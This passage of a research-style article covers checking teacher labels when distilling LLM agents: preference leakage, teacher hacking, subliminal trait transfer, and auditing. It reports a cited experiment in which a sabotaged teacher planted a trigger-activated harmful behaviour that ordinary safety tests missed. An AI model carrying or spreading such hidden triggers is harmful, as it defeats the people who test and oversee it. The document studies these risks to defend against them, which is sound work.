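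Requiring two successes out of two raises this to 82% but throws away 58% of the helpful alternatives.

If the teacher finishes the run, its success can hide how hard the position is for the student, as with AggreVaTe. But the teacher may be the only one that can succeed on tasks the student never completes. CSO trains on preferences, not on the labels alone, so its gains may not carry over fully to SFT on verified labels.

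### Agreement and rescoring

The developer can use agreement between the teacher's own labels as a check, which requires no replay. The teacher labels the same step several times, and the developer keeps the most common action. As with repeated votes from a scorer, this removes random errors but not errors that the labels share.

Zhao and Yu tested a form of agreement in R2S, using a vote on how the teacher's finished runs ended:

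| How R2S selected endings | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 81.9% | 63.1% | 39.5% |
| Judge model | 82.6% | 55.9% | 50.3% |
| True result | 85.9% | 65.0% | 49.0% |

The vote came within 4 points of using the true result on two of the benchmarks but fell almost 10 points short on the third. Agreement on an ending is also stronger evidence than agreement on a single action, because each run's ending reflects the consequences of its actions.

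Rescoring keeps a label only if it scores higher than the student's action. The score-only version of CSO required a margin of at least 0.20 and still achieved more than half of the full method's gain on GAIA. The margin has to allow for scoring noise, especially when the teacher proposes several labels. If five equally good labels have a typical scoring error of 0.2, the highest score will be about 0.23 too high on average.

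The checks catch different errors:

| Error | Run the label | Compare several labels | Rescore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread state | Usually catches it | Only if the teacher misreads it differently each time | Only if the scorer reads it correctly |
| Teacher can't recover | Usually catches it | Often, because the labels vary | Sometimes |
| Hidden knowledge | Misses it, because the action works | Misses it, because the labels agree | Misses it if the scorer also has the knowledge |
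| Invented reason | Misses it, because only the command runs | Sometimes, if the reasons differ | Unlikely, if the reason sounds good |

None of them deals well with a teacher that relies on information the student doesn't have. A developer who gives the teacher extra information can test for this by requesting a second label without it. If the first label is to open `invoice.py` and the second is to keep searching, the student should learn to keep searching.

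### The cost of checking

Li and colleagues counted about 168 million tokens per round for CSO, 19% more than for a method that scored every step and skipped the replay. They list scoring and replays in the count but don't mention the five alternatives that Claude wrote for every step, which could raise the total considerably. Replays also take time because each one has to run to the end, and R2S needs up to 19,200 of them before the student starts training.

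Replay requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, such as a code container or a game emulator. The description of the Pokémon loop includes no check on Gemini's corrections, although the emulator could have reloaded the position before each one. A long game has no final result after 256 steps, so the developer would have to use an intermediate test, such as whether the student reaches the next milestone within a fixed number of steps.

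Labels are harder to test on live systems, because an agent that has sent an email, placed an order or spoken to a customer can't take the action back and try another. Web pages and search results also change between the original run and the replay. A developer can sometimes build a simulated copy, but a label that works there may fail on the real system. Without a copy, the remaining options are checking agreement, rescoring and having a person read a sample of the labels.

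## Errors the scorer and teacher share, and traits the student inherits

Rescoring the teacher's labels helps only if the scorer detects the teacher's mistakes. Models from one family usually have similar training data and methods, so a scorer from the teacher's family may give high scores to bad labels. The Pokémon loop had this risk because its scorer and teacher were both Gemini models.

### Shared mistakes

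Suppose the teacher mislabels 10% of steps, and the scorer misjudges 10% of the labels it checks. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of steps, so the scorer catches 90% of the wrong labels. If both are wrong on the same 10% of steps, the scorer approves every wrong label.

*Error consistency*, a measure from research on image classifiers, covers the cases in between:

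$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. If each model has an error rate of $e$, both are wrong in a share $e^2 + \kappa e(1-e)$ of cases. With $e = 0.1$:

| Overlap | Labels the scorer accepts | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected | Accepted labels that are wrong |
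|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\kappa = 0$) | 82% | 1% | 9% | 1.2% |
| Half ($\kappa = 0.5$) | 91% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Full ($\kappa = 1$) | 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The least useful scorer misses the same errors the teacher makes, so it accepts the most labels. A developer can't tell from a 100% acceptance rate alone whether the teacher is excellent or the scorer is missing the teacher's errors.

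Shared errors can also keep a student's mistake from reaching the teacher, because a scorer that would make the same mistake doesn't flag the step. An independent scorer would flag it, but the teacher would then write the same mistake as the label. Steps that still score low after several rounds of correction may therefore point to something the teacher can't do.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. They extended error consistency to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Nine models judged 39 models' free-text answers to exam-style questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

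Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble good judges and also deserve high scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge marked 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

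A scorer from another developer may still share the teacher's errors. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with similarly capable models from other developers, and found that the errors of more capable models overlapped more. These are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models released by early 2025, so the overlap on agents' steps could be larger or smaller.

### Preference leakage

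A scorer may also overrate the student because the student has learned to write like models related to the scorer. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$. The leakage score for two models is

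$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii} - \bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right], \qquad \bar W_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}, \quad \bar W_j = \frac{W_{jj} + W_{ji}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60%, and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. With Mistral 7B as the student model, leakage depended on how closely each judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. In the first row, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash both wrote the data and judged the students. In the last two rows, they wrote the data, but other GPT and Gemini models were the judges:

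| Relationship between judge and data writer | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score compares two judges with each other, so it can't distinguish bias from a legitimate difference in preference. A smaller test compared GPT-4's judgments with human verdicts instead. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the student trained on its output 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other model.

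Two features of the relabelling loop, supervised fine-tuning and small students, could make leakage worse. Leakage was 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning and 5.2% with DPO preference training, and it was highest in the smallest students. Mixing in other data reduced leakage proportionally, with no clear threshold below which it vanished.

Much of the leakage came from writing style. Rewriting the answers to remove that style cut one pair's leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, so a score for the quality of an agent's reasoning is more exposed to leakage than a score for reaching a milestone. As the student picks up the teacher's style, its average score could rise even if its actions were no better, and fewer of its mistakes would fall below the cut-off.

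### A scorer from another family

A scorer whose errors are independent of the teacher's can be useful even if it is less accurate. Suppose the teacher and a scorer from its family are each wrong on 10% of steps, and their errors overlap by an amount halfway between chance and complete overlap. That scorer accepts wrong labels on 5.5% of steps and rejects good labels on 4.5%. A scorer from another family that is wrong on 20% of steps, but independently of the teacher, accepts wrong labels on 2% and rejects good labels on 18%. The independent scorer wastes more teacher calls but lets fewer mistakes into the training data.

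The evidence for switching families is mixed. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the leakage score was close to zero with both student models. This may be because neither judge favoured its own student, or because both had the same preferences, so that replacing one with the other would change little. A developer can measure how much the scorer's and teacher's errors overlap by having people label a few hundred steps. If each is wrong on 40 of 400 steps, both should be wrong on about 4 of the same steps when their errors are independent, and on all 40 when their errors are fully shared.

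Changing the judge's instructions is a weaker remedy. In the test with human verdicts, telling GPT-4 to avoid the bias left it at 18.3 points, and paraphrasing the answers left it at 18.7. Adjusting the scores with held-out examples reduced it to 7.3. These experiments tested judges of chat answers, and none replaced the scorer in a relabelling loop while keeping the same teacher.

### The teacher as an imperfect target

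Even with a perfectly independent scorer, the student learns to imitate a teacher that is sometimes wrong. Suppose an ideal agent would rerun the tests after 50% of its edits, the teacher does so after 70%, and the student after 20%. Training moves the student toward the teacher's 70%, so it first approaches the ideal and then overshoots it. At 70%, the student is 20 points from the ideal instead of the original 30, but stopping training near 50% would have been better.

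In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call it *teacher hacking* when training brings a student closer to its teacher but further from the behaviour the teacher was meant to represent. To measure this, they used a 3-billion-weight model as the ideal. They trained a smaller teacher and a still smaller student on some of that model's answers, then trained the student on the teacher's probabilities.

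In one experiment, a student trained to summarise news articles made 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's answers. On new articles, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but after a while it moved away from the ideal. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also stop getting closer to the teacher on new articles.

Teacher hacking didn't appear when the teacher or student wrote fresh answers throughout training, or when training stopped after one to three passes. A wider range of prompts and several answers per prompt also reduced it. The Pokémon loop made three passes per iteration, which seems safe. But at that rate, a loop that keeps all its old labels, as DAgger does, would train on a label from the first iteration 60 times over 20 iterations. The new labels added in each iteration would probably limit the damage.

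In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) argues more optimistically that on-policy distillation, unlike training on a process reward model's scores, gives the student no trained scorer to exploit. The student improves its result only by matching a fixed teacher's probabilities.

Verma warns that distillation still fails if the teacher is wrong, has bad habits or has lost accuracy through compression. The book recommends choosing tasks that the teacher solves and the student doesn't, and comparing any compressed teacher with the original before training. That comparison can show that the compressed teacher matches the original, but not that the original is right. The book's own distillation run used easy arithmetic problems and gained about one point, too little to test the argument.

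Later evidence shows that a student can exploit even a teacher that solves problems well. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics with a larger Qwen3 teacher. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers hit the length limit, and none was severely repetitive. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the limit and 38% were severely repetitive.

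The teacher rarely wrote repetitive text but gave it high probabilities when the student wrote it. This is plausible because another repeat is easy to predict once a text has started repeating. If the teacher gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.90, the training signal is $\ln(0.99/0.90) \approx +0.10$, so the student becomes more likely to repeat itself. Testing whether the teacher can solve the tasks would not have revealed this problem.

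Excluding answers that hit the length limit from the loss raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had already had supervised fine-tuning avoided the collapse and reached 16.4%. Relabelling removes this cause of collapse because the teacher writes the target text instead of rating the student's, so the student would learn to repeat itself only if the teacher's labels were repetitive.

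Even with relabelling, the teacher's best action can be a poor choice for a weaker student, as in Ross and Bagnell's example of the road between cliffs. Suppose the teacher repairs bugs by restructuring the code 80% of the time and making a small edit 20% of the time. The student restructures 30% of the time and makes a small edit 70% of the time. It succeeds in 10% of its restructurings and 60% of its small edits, for an overall rate of 45%. If it copies the teacher's proportions before it gets better at restructuring, its success rate drops to 20%.

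*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that if the teacher tends to prefer actions after which the student does badly, a small update moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's lowers the student's expected reward.

### Outcome checks

A test suite has no family resemblance to the teacher, so it can catch errors that both models make. Several methods use such checks to decide when to trust a teacher in on-policy distillation:

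- *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) has the teacher attempt each problem a few times and checks the answers with a program. If the teacher is reliable enough, the student learns from its probabilities. Otherwise, the student trains on the outcome reward with GRPO.
- Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, use a program's verdicts to decide when to trust the teacher's probabilities.
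- *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) compares the teacher's total signal for a run with the run's outcome and drops runs where the two disagree. If the failed invoice repair received a positive total, training would ignore it.

The first method beat ordinary distillation in all six of its single-domain tests, which covered mathematics, code and instruction following. The second beat ordinary distillation on reasoning and coding. However, switching to GRPO also gives the student a new source of correct information, so the first method's gains may not come only from avoiding bad teaching.

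*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that a teacher must solve a problem to teach it. Teachers with additional post-training improved their students even when the training set contained only problems those teachers got wrong, while teachers built by the same recipe as the student gave little benefit even on problems they got right. A failed solution can still contain many good steps, so discarding all of it may waste useful training data. There is more reason to check the teacher's label when it is a single command, because that command may be the mistake.

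None of these methods trained an agent on relabelled windows. The closest test is the replay experiment with CSO, where checking corrections by their outcomes helped. But an outcome check covers only what the task measures, so the student can pick up a habit unrelated to code from a repair that passes every test.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes answers that contain anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The student trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction, yet afterwards it is more likely to name the cat as its favourite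 animal.

A simple calculation shows why a shared base model matters. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the trait is a small change $\delta$ to the teacher's weights. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the number task change with its weights. The trait then shifts those outputs by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to match them under a squared-error loss, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between this change and the trait is

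$$\delta^\top(\eta J^\top J \delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Imitating the teacher's numbers moves the student towards the trait, or at worst leaves it where it was. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different weights, which can imitate the same numbers by changing in some other direction. The calculation covers only small changes and doesn't explain why some traits transfer much better than others.

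Filtering for content doesn't stop this kind of transfer, because the original data contained only numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports earlier work that found the signal mainly in a few *divergence tokens*, the positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the loss removed most of the transfer. But finding them requires comparing teachers with different traits, which is difficult when nobody suspects a trait.

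Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In their experiments with a Qwen2.5 model, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at one LoRA setting, but the effect weakened at higher and lower settings and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 showed no transfer. At the setting that gave 50.4%, the rate fell to 12.9% when they removed the training system prompt and to 19.9% when they replaced it with another. An agent normally runs with the system prompt it trained with, so this sensitivity to the prompt offers little protection.

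Full fine-tuning may not reliably prevent trait transfer either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer without LoRA in models that had not yet had chat training. It also found transfer between models that didn't share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Transfer between two models could work in only one direction.

Transfer across model families seems to depend partly on the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated open models, did not pass preferences for cats, dogs or tigers to each other through filtered numbers. After training on OLMo's numbers, Qwen chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary text carried a trait between architectures even though number data mostly had not.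 A relabelling teacher writes reasoning in ordinary language, so the number experiments may make a teacher from another family look safer than it is.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also trained chains of students, each on data from the previous student. Where the trait reached the first student, it faded slowly over later generations. This matters if a developer uses one finished student to teach the next.

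The risk from a shared base is greatest in methods such as HINT-SD, where the teacher is a copy of the student with extra instructions. The teacher in the subliminal experiments also often got its trait from its instructions, so a developer should keep irrelevant preferences out of the teacher's prompt.

A scorer can also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students trained with GRPO picked up a judge's preference through its scores alone, though only in some of the 48 combinations of students, judges, tasks and traits. The experiments detected no transfer when the judge had the same preference but came from another model. This is the most direct evidence for using an unrelated scorer. The relabelling loop uses scores only to choose windows, so much less of a preference can reach the student this way, but nobody has measured how much does.

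### Testing the student and auditing the labels

Task scores won't reveal a trait the task doesn't measure, so a developer has to look for it separately. One way is to ask the student questions unrelated to the task before and after training, with and without the agent's usual system prompt. The test should also check behaviour such as whether the student reports failures honestly and leaves forbidden files alone.

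Small tests are likely to miss small changes. A developer needs about 1,050 answers from each version of the student to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%. Nief and colleagues used 5,000 answers for each measurement.

The questions also have to cover more than the teacher's known traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related preferences, which a test for the teacher's exact trait would miss. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* instead examines the student's LoRA weights. Its test compares the weight changes with directions that represent particular words in the base model, and it identified the acquired traits without access to the training data.

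Some inherited traits appear only after a trigger. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a sabotaged teacher and training prompts that contained its trigger. The student learned to behave harmfully when the trigger appeared but became better at refusing ordinary harmful requests, so a standard safety test would have shown an improvement. This was an attack, so it doesn't suggest that such triggers arise in normal training.

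A human audit can catch visible mistakes that the scorer and teacher share. These mistakes remain in labels the scorer accepted and steps it never flagged, so the audit should sample both. If 10% of accepted labels are wrong, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one wrong label. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 18%, and raising it to 95% would take about 300 labels.

People also make mistakes, as the disagreements between AgentProcessBench's two experts showed. Several scorer studies used human labels to measure accuracy, but none trained students with and without an audit of the teacher's labels. An audit would also do little against subliminal learning, because the commands and explanations would look sensible to a reader.
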